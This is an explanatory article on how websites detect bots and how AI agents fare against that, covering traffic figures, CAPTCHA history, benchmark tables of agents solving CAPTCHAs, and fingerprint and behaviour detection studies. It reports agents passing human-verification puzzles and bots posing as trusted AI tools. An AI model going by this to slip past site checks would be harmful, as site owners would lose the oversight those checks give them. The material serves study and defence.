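# Website bot detection and AI agents that act for users

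## Bots, agents and the defences websites built

Website bot detection is the practice of telling software apart from people among a site's visitors, so that the site's owner can block the software, slow it down or let it through. The methods range from a plain text file of instructions to puzzles, browser checks and contract terms. AI agents have complicated this work because they are software acting for customers. An agent takes an instruction from a person and carries it out on websites, using a language model to choose its steps.

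Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes, size 42, for under €100. The agent searches a shop's online catalogue, reads a dozen product pages, puts a pair in the basket and goes to the checkout, where a page asking the visitor to confirm that they are human stops the order. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an article from The Verge that lists buying new shoes, making dinner reservations and cleaning inboxes among the tasks OpenAI, Meta and Google promise their agents can handle. But early users increasingly complain that their agents are blocked at the last moment, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026).

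Websites sometimes block AI agents unintentionally. In *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, Parvez (2026) attributes agents' access problems to security concerns, deliberate blocking, and systems that mistake agents for scrapers. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), which retells that article, describes how Muse, Meta's consumer agent, ran into human-verification checks at Walmart. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, and according to the company, the checks were not meant to stop Muse.

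### Bots, crawlers, scrapers and agents

A bot is any software that sends requests to a website without a person operating each step. A crawler is a bot that follows links from page to page and collects their content, which is how search engines build their indexes. A scraper is a bot that copies particular data from pages, such as prices, for use somewhere else. People use "crawler" and "scraper" loosely, and one program can do both jobs.

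By this definition an AI agent is also a bot, but it differs from other bots in who directs it. Lee's *The age of agents*, an announcement from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, compares OpenAI's crawler GPTBot with an agent told to book a cheap return flight to New York. GPTBot does one repetitive job for OpenAI, fetching and indexing pages, while the booking agent works for the user who gave the instruction. The company that runs such an agent as a product is its operator, and one operator may serve many users with unrelated requests.

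Akamai, another company that filters web traffic, reorganised its directory of AI bots along similar lines in September 2026. *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic* (Lyons, 2026) distinguishes crawlers that gather text for training models (GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot), crawlers that index pages for AI search (OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot), and "fetchers and agents" that open a page in response to a user's request (ChatGPT-User, Claude-User). A publisher that refuses to supply training data may still want an assistant to open an article when a reader asks for it.

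AI agents are different from "user agents", an older term that causes confusion. In web engineering, a user agent is any program that fetches pages on a person's behalf, such as Chrome or Firefox. Each request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser or bot identifies itself. A browser controlled by an AI agent sends this string too.

Where that browser runs greatly affects what the site can learn about the visitor. A cloud-hosted agent uses a browser on its operator's servers, or on servers rented from a firm such as Browserbase. The shoe shop receives a connection from a data centre, with no sign of who the customer is or where they live. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes these servers as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. A local agent uses a browser on the user's own device, as Perplexity's Comet browser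 and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome do. Its requests come over the customer's home connection, often while the customer is already logged in to their account, so the shop has much less evidence to distinguish them from the customer's own clicks.

### How much of the traffic is automated

More than half the traffic that reaches sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Cloudflare sells bot controls, and in the same post it offers site owners tools to see automated visitors, decide which to admit, and charge them. Most figures on the subject come from companies that sell such products.

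Cloudflare's public tracker measures bots' share of requests for HTML pages, so it leaves out most of what people do online through video, apps and email, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains. In June 2026 the tracker put that share at 57.6%, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, which warns against reading too much into the number. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* reported a share of about 56%, with a peak of 62% in the preceding week and more than 90% in Gibraltar. By late August Cloudflare had told reporters in Japan that bots made about 60% of requests for HTML content, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*.

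Even on Cloudflare's own numbers, it is doubtful that June was the month when bots first overtook people, although much of the coverage treated it that way. VPNCentral cites an earlier Cloudflare review in which bots unrelated to AI already made more page requests than humans at the start of 2025.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed the crossing to agents. Data from HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against fraud and bots, suggest other causes. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports that about half the traffic HUMAN observes comes from machines, but only about 2% comes from agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises HUMAN's annual report, gives a similar figure but as a share of *AI-driven* traffic. It puts agents at 1.7% of that traffic in December 2025, and training crawlers at 68% and scrapers at 32%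 over the whole year. If the second base is correct, agents were under 1% of all traffic. Either way, the vast majority of automated visits at the turn of the year came from older kinds of bot.

Agent traffic is growing very fast from that small base, but estimates of the rate vary widely. HUMAN's annual report found that it rose 7,851% in a year, roughly eightyfold, while scraper traffic rose 597%, according to Fortune (2026). Cloudflare's figure at the August briefing was about 1,700%. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a competitor of both, saw AI agent traffic rise 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. These companies watch different sites over different periods and define "agent" differently. Growth has also been uneven. HUMAN's count fell 4.3% in May 2026, while the share of agent traffic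 that sites blocked kept rising, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*.

The mix of agents can change within months. In May, HUMAN Security attributed 47% of agent traffic to Comet, 20.3% to OpenAI's Atlas browser and 18.6% to the Claude extension. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October Muse sent 59% of agent requests and Comet 3.6%. HUMAN Security counts agents only on its own customers' sites, and identifies them by their behaviour, the names they give and, where it can, integrations with publishers. Its count misses any agent that it mistakes for a person.

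### What the defences were built to stop

Site owners built their defences to stop harmful bots rather than shoppers. One of the main targets was credential stuffing, in which an attacker uses software to try passwords leaked from one site on many others, hoping that people have reused them. Cloudflare found in 2024 that more than 60% of traffic to login pages across its network was automated, although not every automated login is an attack. Scalpers use bots to buy up concert tickets or limited-edition trainers and resell them at a markup. Scrapers copy a competitor's prices or a publisher's articles. Other bots register fake accounts in bulk, post spam, or run stolen card numbers through a checkout to learn which still work.

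Most of this harm depends on volume. A thief can type stolen passwords by hand but needs a program to try a million overnight. Detecting automation was therefore an easier substitute for detecting bad intent, which a server cannot observe directly.

### The layers a request meets

Few sites use every defence, and the order varies, but a request to a well-protected shop passes through something like the following.

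Robots.txt is a text file at a fixed address on a site, in which the owner lists bots by name and the parts of the site they should stay out of. A well-behaved crawler fetches the file first and follows the rules under its name, but the file can't force a bot to comply. The format has been an internet standard, RFC 9309, since 2022, and Cloudflare checks for the file when scoring how ready a site is for agents. Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites use robots.txt to keep out well-behaved AI crawlers, according to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. Zyte sells scraping tools, so its interests are opposed to Cloudflare's.

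A robots.txt file is also useless against a visitor with no name to list. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon had no name to list for Muse and relied on its Conditions of Use instead. A server can also check the user-agent string on each request against a list, but the sender writes that string and can set it to anything. *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* (Manic, 2026) reports that what appeared to be the busiest AI crawler on Manic's own site was a credential scanner using a nonprofit's name.

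To check network reputation, a site, or a security company it hires, looks up the internet address each request comes from. The lookup shows whether the address belongs to a home connection, a mobile network or a data centre, and whether abuse has come from it before. Cloud-hosted agents are at a disadvantage in this check because they share data centres with many other bots.

A **browser fingerprint** is a profile of a visitor's browser and device that a site builds using a script on the page and details of the connection. Detection systems compare the fingerprint with what the browser named in the user-agent string would normally produce, and with fingerprints they already associate with automation.

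Detection systems also look at how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and usually combine all the evidence into a single score. Cloudflare's *Bot Attack trends for Jan-Jul 2020* describes an early system of this kind. Requests that matched fixed rules counted as definitely automated unless they came from a bot Cloudflare had verified. A machine-learning model trained on traffic from across the network classified others as likely automated and the rest as likely human. Separate engines analysed behaviour and ran JavaScript checks in the browser. Cloudflare's newer Precursor tool monitors a visitor throughout the session instead of checking once at the start, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*.

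**Challenge.** When the score is inconclusive, the site can show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, or run a check in the background. The order for running shoes ended at this layer.

**Login and contract terms.** Requiring visitors to log in links their actions to an account that the site's owner can suspend. Terms of use, which rely on contract law, can forbid all automated access, including access that the site's technical defences fail to detect.

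### Automated and wanted

These layers rest on the assumption that automated visitors are unwanted, which was never quite true, since nearly every site wants search engines to crawl it. Owners therefore made exceptions. Cloudflare keeps a list of "verified bots" that it has vetted. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers. Approving crawlers by name works well because each belongs to one company and does one job, so the owner knows roughly what it will do.

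These defences suit agents poorly. An agent's name identifies its operator but gives little information about its task, which changes with every user. Its requests can also look like a scraper's, since an agent comparing a dozen pairs of shoes requests the same pages as a rival's price scraper. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that about 85% of the agent requests the security firm HUMAN saw in October 2026 went to product and search pages, and few went to checkout.

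A better automation score would not help the shop decide whether to sell the shoes to an agent. Cloudflare runs a remote browser, Browser Rendering, which agents can use and which signs its requests so that sites can verify where they come from. Lee notes that it always receives a bot score of 1, which correctly identifies its traffic as certainly automated.

Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it recorded between July and September 2026, according to *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026). More than 65% of its customers had met agents at logins, registrations, checkouts and similar points. The 97.7% figure depends on Arkose's own judgement of which agents were legitimate, but it suggests that shops usually have little information with which to identify an agent. *AI agent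 traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes malicious bots that already pose as trusted AI tools, so shops can't simply trust the identity an agent claims.

A research post from Cloudflare, which builds these defences, argues that "bots vs. humans" will stop being the important distinction. It proposes asking instead whether traffic is an attack, whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the visitors it sends back, and whether a login from a new country is expected. The shoe purchase does well on such tests because it isn't an attack, puts little load on the server and ends in a sale.

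A shop may still refuse a personal agent. Meta says that doing so turns away the customer behind it, according to Neely (2026) in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Neely adds that a business might refuse anyway because it has spent years building a direct relationship with its buyers and does not want another company to come between them, keep the data and take a cut of the margin.

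## CAPTCHAs as tests of being human

The page that stopped the order for running shoes was a CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it in *CAPTCHA* (2003) as an automated test that humans can pass but current computer programs can't. They argued that any program with a high success rate on such a test could be used to solve an open problem in AI. They called this a win-win situation, because either the problem stays unsolved and the test keeps bots out, or someone solves it and AI advances. In the second case, the website owner loses a defence.

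### Ability, presence and intent

A CAPTCHA directly tests whether a visitor can do a particular task at a particular moment, but site owners usually want to know whether a person is present and, ultimately, whether the visitor means harm.

A correct answer to a CAPTCHA is good evidence that a person is present only while machines fail at the task. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), published by the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), cautiously describes the tasks as "believed to be relatively easy for humans but difficult for robots".

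A human's presence is weak evidence of good intent. Scalpers can solve CAPTCHAs by hand, and attackers can pay people to solve them for their bots. Inferring good intent from a solved CAPTCHA was still useful against high-volume abuse, because a spammer opening ten thousand accounts has to get ten thousand CAPTCHAs solved.

Legitimate visitors can fail these tests too. A blind customer at the page means no harm but can't read distorted letters. In the running shoes example, the user also means no harm and the agent may well be able to solve the CAPTCHA, but nobody is sitting at the page.

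### From distorted text to background checks

The search engine AltaVista patented a test based on slightly distorted images of text in 1998. Such tests worked because people could read the warped letters, while optical character recognition, the software that turns pictures of text into text, mostly couldn't. That advantage didn't last. Notes from a W3C task force cite research in which character-recognition software broke about 20% of traditional CAPTCHAs, and pattern-matching programs sometimes did better. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a paper on Google's research site, mentions reported break rates as high as 60% for Microsoft's Hotmail and adds that many users found the distorted characters frustrating. It proposed having visitors describe a video in three words instead.

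Making the letters harder for software to read also made them harder for people, so designers changed the task. In image grids, the visitor picks out every square that contains a certain object, such as a bus or a traffic light. The designers assumed that machines could read characters but couldn't recognise objects in varied scenes. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the best-known example. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews earlier attacks on it. Researchers' software solved about 71% of its image challenges in 2016, and by 2024 came close to a perfect score on grids of familiar objects.

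When image recognition improved, CAPTCHA designers responded with small games. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, call these logic CAPTCHAs and cite Arkose Labs, whose puzzles have visitors rotate objects or match icons. A program that can name the objects in a picture may still be unable to work out which way to turn them. But models that combine vision with reasoning now do well on many of these games.

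Google's reCAPTCHA v3 removed the puzzle. It monitors how a visitor behaves and gives the site a risk score, which the site can use to admit the visitor, ask for more evidence or refuse access. Most visitors therefore have no task to complete. reCAPTCHA v3 isn't a CAPTCHA under the 2003 definition, because visitors don't have to demonstrate an ability. The site uses indirect evidence to estimate whether a human is present.

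Old designs remain in use alongside new ones. According to Salman and Bicakci, many sites still prefer reCAPTCHA v2 to v3 because v2 is easy to integrate and verifies the user explicitly. In 2019, W3C's *Updated Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA Note Published* listed visual and audio puzzles, both versions of reCAPTCHA, biometrics, and blinded verification tokens among the methods in use. The tokens are meant to spare visitors repeated tests.

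Cloudflare's version, Turnstile, is a small box on a page that usually shows the visitor "Verify you are human", then "Verifying...", then "Success!". Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) reports that Turnstile and the company's full-page security checks appear 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023, 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025. Cloudflare attributes the growth to more bot attacks, which have led its customers to spend more on security. The figures include appearances to both people and bots, so they don't measure how many people had to do anything.

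### How AI agents fare

In May 2025 AI agents were bad at CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a real browser on 225 puzzles modelled on commercial ones. It left out distorted text and simple image classification because basic programs could already solve those. The puzzles were of 20 types, including Dice Count, Rotation Match, Slide Puzzle, Path Finder, Click Order and Hold Button.

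People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and the next best solved 25%. All nine agents could pick out an animal, but none could count dice or complete the slide puzzle. These scores are rough because each agent attempted only one puzzle of each type.

Within nine months much of that gap had closed. Liu and colleagues report that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were solving Select Animal every time, and leading models solved 80–90% of Bingo puzzles, which only two of the nine agents had managed in 2025. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA from real websites and found a similar split. The models could reliably solve puzzles that depend on recognising something, at about the cost and speed of a person, but found it much harder to solve those that needed precise positioning or several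 steps of spatial reasoning.

Liu and colleagues responded by designing 27 new puzzle types. People solved 98.8% of these puzzles, in about 31 seconds on average, while the best agent solved 5.9%. Some of that difference comes from selection, because they kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly strong model, solved fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. The result shows that in early 2026 it was still possible to design puzzles that were easy for people and hard for agents, but not how long such puzzles would stay hard for agents once developers began training models on them.

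The fullest results on how agents cope with more realistic conditions come from Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for Humanity's Last Line of Verification. They tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle:

- typing out a distorted code
- clicking parts of a photograph in a given order
- clicking icons in a given order
- dragging a slider to close a gap
- dragging a jigsaw piece into place
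- choosing all the images that match a category
- choosing the patch that completes a picture
- swapping tiles to restore an image
- rearranging a small board to make five in a row
- answering logic or arithmetic questions

Each agent saw a page, acted on it, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps, attempts or time. The time limit was 20 minutes per puzzle, far longer than a shopper would spend. In further tests, Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzle with other web content and decoy buttons, made five of the puzzle types harder, and, for eight types, checked the agent's recorded actions as well as its answer. An agent passed the last of these tests only if its actions were consistent with having worked through the puzzle.

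The table gives average success rates in percent. The last two columns cover the same eight types, so they can be compared directly.

| Model | Clean page (10 types) | Cluttered page (10 types) | Harder variants (5 types) | Answer checked (8 types) | Answer and process checked (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
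| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

On clean pages, four of the eight agents read every distorted code correctly, so the oldest kind of CAPTCHA gave no protection against them. The hardest task was clicking icons in order, on which the eight agents averaged 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 96% on eight of the ten CAPTCHA types, but only about 56% on that one.

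Clutter had a modest effect. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's average by about eleven points and three other agents' averages by eight to ten, while GPT-5.4's average barely changed. But GPT-5.4's scores on individual puzzles changed sharply, rising from 68.5% to 100% on the slider and falling from 61.5% to 26% on the board puzzle. There is no obvious reason why clutter would help with a slider, so some of these differences may be noise.

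Harder variants lowered scores more. On the same five types, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from about 98% on the normal versions to 62% on the harder ones, GPT-5.4's from about 79% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 74% to 24%.

The check on the process changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest agent without it, had the largest drop, from 88% to under 24%. That put it behind GPT-5.4 and the new leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 45%. The agents had often found the right answer, but in a way that the simulator rejected. On the board puzzle, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the check about 90% of the time.

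These results come from a simulator, and Song and colleagues don't claim to reproduce the defences of real websites. They also report no human scores, so it's unclear how many people the process check would turn away. A site owner would need to know that before using a similar check.

Newer models do much better. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng et al., 2026) tested nine process-checked types in October and found success rates of 26.7% to 80% for GPT-5.5 and 23.3% to 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the software around the model. The set of puzzles isn't identical to the earlier one, so the comparison with 45% is approximate. Neither model is the newest any more, so current rates may well be higher.

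How strongly a correct answer indicates that a visitor is human depends on the ratio of people's pass rate to agents' pass rate. Suppose people pass a puzzle 93% of the time. If agents pass 40% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by about 2.3. If agents pass 80% of the time, it multiplies those odds by less than 1.2, which hardly justifies asking visitors to solve the puzzle.

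Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate for machines is a critical failure, because one success may be enough for an attacker to reach sensitive data. This is right for a login page, where one stolen account does harm. It is less clear for a ticket shop trying to stop bulk purchases, because a puzzle that takes time and money on every attempt can still slow a bot down. Running GPT-5.2 on the new puzzles cost more than $3,100 in total, and the models that reason more heavily could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single hard puzzle. But such costs have tended to fall, and Wang and colleagues had already found that solving recognition puzzles costs about as much with a model as with a person.

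### What the tests cost people

The accessibility problem is as old as the 2003 definition. May's W3C draft *Inaccessibility of Visually-Oriented Anti-Robot Tests*, published that November, warned that visual tests were a major problem for people who are blind, have low vision or have a learning disability such as dyslexia. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"* says that most tests designed to block software also block people who are deaf or hard of hearing and people with cognitive disabilities. The interactive tests also shut out non-English speakers, according to Information Matters' summary of W3C's 2021 draft on the subject.

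CAPTCHAs can exclude people with cognitive disabilities, even those who see and hear well. In 2014 Sajka, who later co-edited W3C's guidance on CAPTCHAs, circulated a list of what these users find difficult, including time limits, procedures with several steps, distorted speech, and buttons whose purpose isn't obvious. Some people also struggle to get used to CAPTCHAs because there are so many versions, and each redesign to keep out bots adds to this difficulty.

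Websites usually offer blind users an audio puzzle, in which the visitor types the digits they hear or answers a question about a sound. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven such schemes that websites use, with 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. On average, the participants solved 61.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt. They solved 23.3% of Google's audio puzzles, while the AI systems in the study solved between 70% and 97% of them.

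The human figures understate individual success rates because Ding and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved at the first attempt only if all three people who tried it succeeded. If the three results were independent, 23.3% would correspond to an individual success rate of about 62%. That is still low for a feature whose purpose is accessibility, and still below the AI systems' lowest score.

The other schemes show how hard it is to block AI systems without making puzzles difficult for people. People solved every puzzle from Geetest, a Chinese provider, at the first attempt, but so did nearly all the AI systems. AI systems solved a telephone-style puzzle at most 30% of the time, but it was as hard for people as Google's. Ding and colleagues propose a design based on an auditory illusion, which every participant passed and no AI system did. They didn't test it against a model trained on that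 kind of sound, so its advantage may be temporary, like those of earlier designs.

For people who can do the puzzles, the main drawbacks are lost time and irritation. Liu and colleagues' new types take 31 seconds on average, so a shop that showed one to a million visitors would use up about 8,600 hours of their time, and some would leave.

Checks that run in the background save time when they work, but can be confusing when they fail. Before redesigning its challenge pages, Cloudflare tested them with eight people in eight countries. Red error messages made participants feel that they had failed, and some gave up on problems that another try would have fixed. A "Send Feedback" link confused them because they didn't know whether the feedback would go to the website, Cloudflare or their internet provider. The company also found text as small as 10 pixels. It now aims to meet the strictest level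 of W3C's accessibility guidelines, and has replaced the feedback link with one that leads to instructions for fixing the problem. Eight people are enough to find confusing wording but not to estimate how often visitors give up. Cloudflare said it would track completion and abandonment rates after the redesign.

The burden is also uneven. Cloudflare explains in an October 2025 post that hundreds or thousands of people may share one internet address, especially in developing regions. If a site judges visitors by their address, one person's abuse can lead the site to block everyone who shares that address or subject them to extra checks.

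### When the customer solves the puzzle

Suppose the agent buying the running shoes stops at the CAPTCHA and hands the page to its user. The user solves the puzzle and hands control back, and the agent completes the checkout. Everyone has acted honestly, and a human has passed the test.

The shop knows at best that a person was there for a few seconds to answer the CAPTCHA correctly. It doesn't know that software chose the shoes, filled in the address and is about to pay. If the shop concludes that a person is operating the whole visit, it is mistaken, although the customer hasn't lied.

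If agents can often solve CAPTCHAs too, the shop can't tell from a correct answer whether the customer stepped in, even for a few seconds. In that case, the customer's effort may make a moral difference, but it gives the shop almost no extra information. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the agent would have been permitted to solve the puzzle itself.

The solved puzzle also gives the shop no information about intent. A scalper's bot that sends its puzzles to a paid stranger would produce the same record, with a human answer in the middle of an automated visit. Solving a puzzle is no evidence that the solver is connected to the order, as the customer is by wanting the shoes and authorising the purchase, and the stranger is not.

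Making the customer come to the screen to solve a CAPTCHA can still be useful because it takes a little human time for each order. That hardly matters to someone buying one pair of shoes but would be tedious for someone buying five hundred. This discourages bulk buying as long as agents can't solve the puzzle and paid solvers aren't cheap. The shop could also limit the number of pairs per customer directly, without a CAPTCHA.

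When a bot check runs in the background, the customer may have no puzzle to solve and so no way to help the agent pass. The score can reflect the agent's activity as well as the customer's, so the shop could reject an order even while the customer is at the screen. If the shop needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase, it would do better to show them the basket and total and ask them to confirm.

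## Detecting agents from their browsers and behaviour

Background checks compare each visit with examples of how people and software use websites, so the site has to collect information about every visitor.

### From signals to a decision

When an AI agent opens a shop's page, a script on the page records signals such as the screen size the browser reports and the timing of clicks and keystrokes. The detection system turns these signals into features, numbers such as typing speed that it can compare between visits. A classifier, a program trained on examples from known visitors, combines the features into a score. The shop compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to let the visitor continue, present a challenge or block the visit.

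Here *h* is the record of a visit and Φ(*h*) is the list of features computed from it. The classifier estimates *p*, the probability that a visitor with those features is software, and the shop intervenes when *p* is at least the threshold τ. A lower threshold catches more bots but stops more people. As long as some people get a higher *p* than some bots, every threshold will miss some bots or stop some people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a separate threshold for each operation. A shop could then let almost anyone read product pages but require stronger evidence at the checkout.

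Cloudflare's session-monitoring tool Precursor, released in July 2026, keeps updating a visitor's score as their behaviour changes and can recheck someone who has already passed a challenge, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Its script sends data to Cloudflare's servers at intervals, and the servers check whether different kinds of signal are consistent with each other, according to Verdict. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* says the tool monitors the whole session because modern automation can look legitimate in short bursts.

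Researchers usually measure such detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the visits assigned to a group that belong to it. Recall is the share of a group's visits that the detector correctly assigns to it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect detector scores 1. When there are several groups, researchers average the F1 scores across them.

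### Five studies from 2026

Detectors use browser fingerprints and **behavioural biometrics**, the patterns in a visitor's typing, scrolling and pointer movement. Most of a fingerprint is available as soon as the page loads, while behavioural evidence builds up during the visit. Both can help determine whether the visitor is a person and, if not, which agent it is.

Five research teams published tests of these methods between May and July 2026. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used both kinds of evidence to compare agents with people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison but examined the connection more closely and included traditional crawlers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used only browser and connection evidence, to see how much a site can learn without observing behaviour.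 *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) studied how detectors built to tell people from bots classify agents. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the visitor was an agent and tried to identify its language model.

| Study | Agents | People | Other software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 runs | None | Browser, behaviour |
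| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, 1,050 tasks each | None | None | Behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 runs each | 30 people on one laptop | 3 crawlers, 30 runs each | Connection, timing, behaviour |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents | 40 visits from two computers | 6 scraping and automation tools | Browser, connection |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, 1,025 sessions | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Simulated bots | Mainly behaviour |

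### Telling agents from people

For the FP-Agent study, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They gave each visitor a separate, random address on the site, so they always knew who was visiting. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, the Claude extension, Comet, Manus, and two open-source tools, Browser Use and Skyvern. The classifier, also called FP-Agent, labelled each visit as one of the seven agents or as human.

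The detector reached an F1 of about 0.82 using browser evidence alone and above 0.999 using behaviour alone. With both, it made no errors on the test data.

Browser evidence did worse because many browser properties depend on the computer rather than the agent. Atlas, Browser Use and the Claude extension produced the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier confused them. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues caution that the students used their own computers, which made overlap less likely. An agent running on its user's computer could have a fingerprint much closer to the user's.

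Kang and colleagues also found behaviour more informative. They had agents and people visit seven short pages with tasks such as filling in a field, scrolling through a panel or answering a quiz question. Their classifier identified every visitor correctly from behaviour. Its accuracy was 86% when it used the timing of requests, 82% when it used the headers sent with each request, and 77% when it used how the browser set up its encrypted connection.

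Fayolle and colleagues got much better results with browser evidence alone, identifying the visitor 93% of the time. Adding connection evidence raised accuracy to 99.3%, without any behavioural data. The two teams tested different agents and collected different browser properties, so neither 0.82 nor 93% shows how well browser fingerprinting works in general. Both teams found that combining several kinds of evidence worked best.

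In FP-Agent's best-known result, the classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's tools blocked only Manus. The comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues had trained their classifier on those seven agents, but tested only Cloudflare's free controls, which mainly target AI crawlers. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. The result shows that site owners shouldn't expect the free controls to stop agents. It provides little evidence about Cloudflare's paid products, and none about Precursor, which came out two months later.

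Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. FP-Agent's behavioural score stopped improving after about three minutes, and the agents typically finished a task in that time. With browser evidence added, one minute was enough. In Kang and colleagues' tests, connection evidence was most useful at the start of a visit, and the combined F1 was only a little above 0.6 after three requests. A shop that waits for a confident verdict may not get it until after the agent has completed a purchase.

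### When a detector has only two labels

Many bot detectors sort visitors into two groups, people and bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such classifiers on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and on simulated bots, and tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude carried out web tasks in Chrome. Three labelled 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth labelled every session as a bot.

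Choudhary and colleagues then added agent sessions to the training data and gave them their own label. They trained three types of classifier ten times each, and none missed an agent session. They conclude that the original failure was "architectural", because a detector with two labels has no label for a third kind of visitor.

But the classifiers had also trained on examples of agents. The team acknowledges that a two-label detector trained with agents marked as bots would catch them as well. The third label adds the option of treating agents differently from scrapers.

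The team had expected to detect agents by their pauses while the model reasons, and designed four features to measure this. None of the four proved necessary. The classifiers were detecting traces of the software that operates the browser, not of the model's reasoning. A simple script that uses the same software might therefore look much like an agent.

Xu and Li tested this possibility on a copy of a shopping website. They recorded 720 visits by twelve people, three kinds of agent and six kinds of bot, some of which used the agents' own tools to pose as agents. All four of their classifiers correctly labelled every human visit in the test data, and every error confused a bot with an agent. One classifier made no errors, but two others labelled about 13% of bot visits as agents, which are the errors that matter most to a shop that wants to serve agents and refuse scrapers.

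Xu and Li also tested directly for a language model, using what is in effect a CAPTCHA that admits machines. The visitor reads a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and answers a question about it. Eight language models got 85% to 100% of the answers right, while two simple scripts got 21% and 4%. The method makes mass abuse more expensive because each attempt uses paid computing time. However, Xu and Li note that an attacker can also use a language model, either throughout or only to answer the question before a script takes over.

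### Which agent, and which model

A particular agent is easier to recognise when it runs in the cloud, because operators tend to use standard set-ups with distinctive settings. Much of a local agent's fingerprint comes from the user's computer. Fayolle and colleagues could recognise ChatGPT Agent every time just from how it set up an encrypted connection, but they often confused local agents with one another when they used only this evidence.

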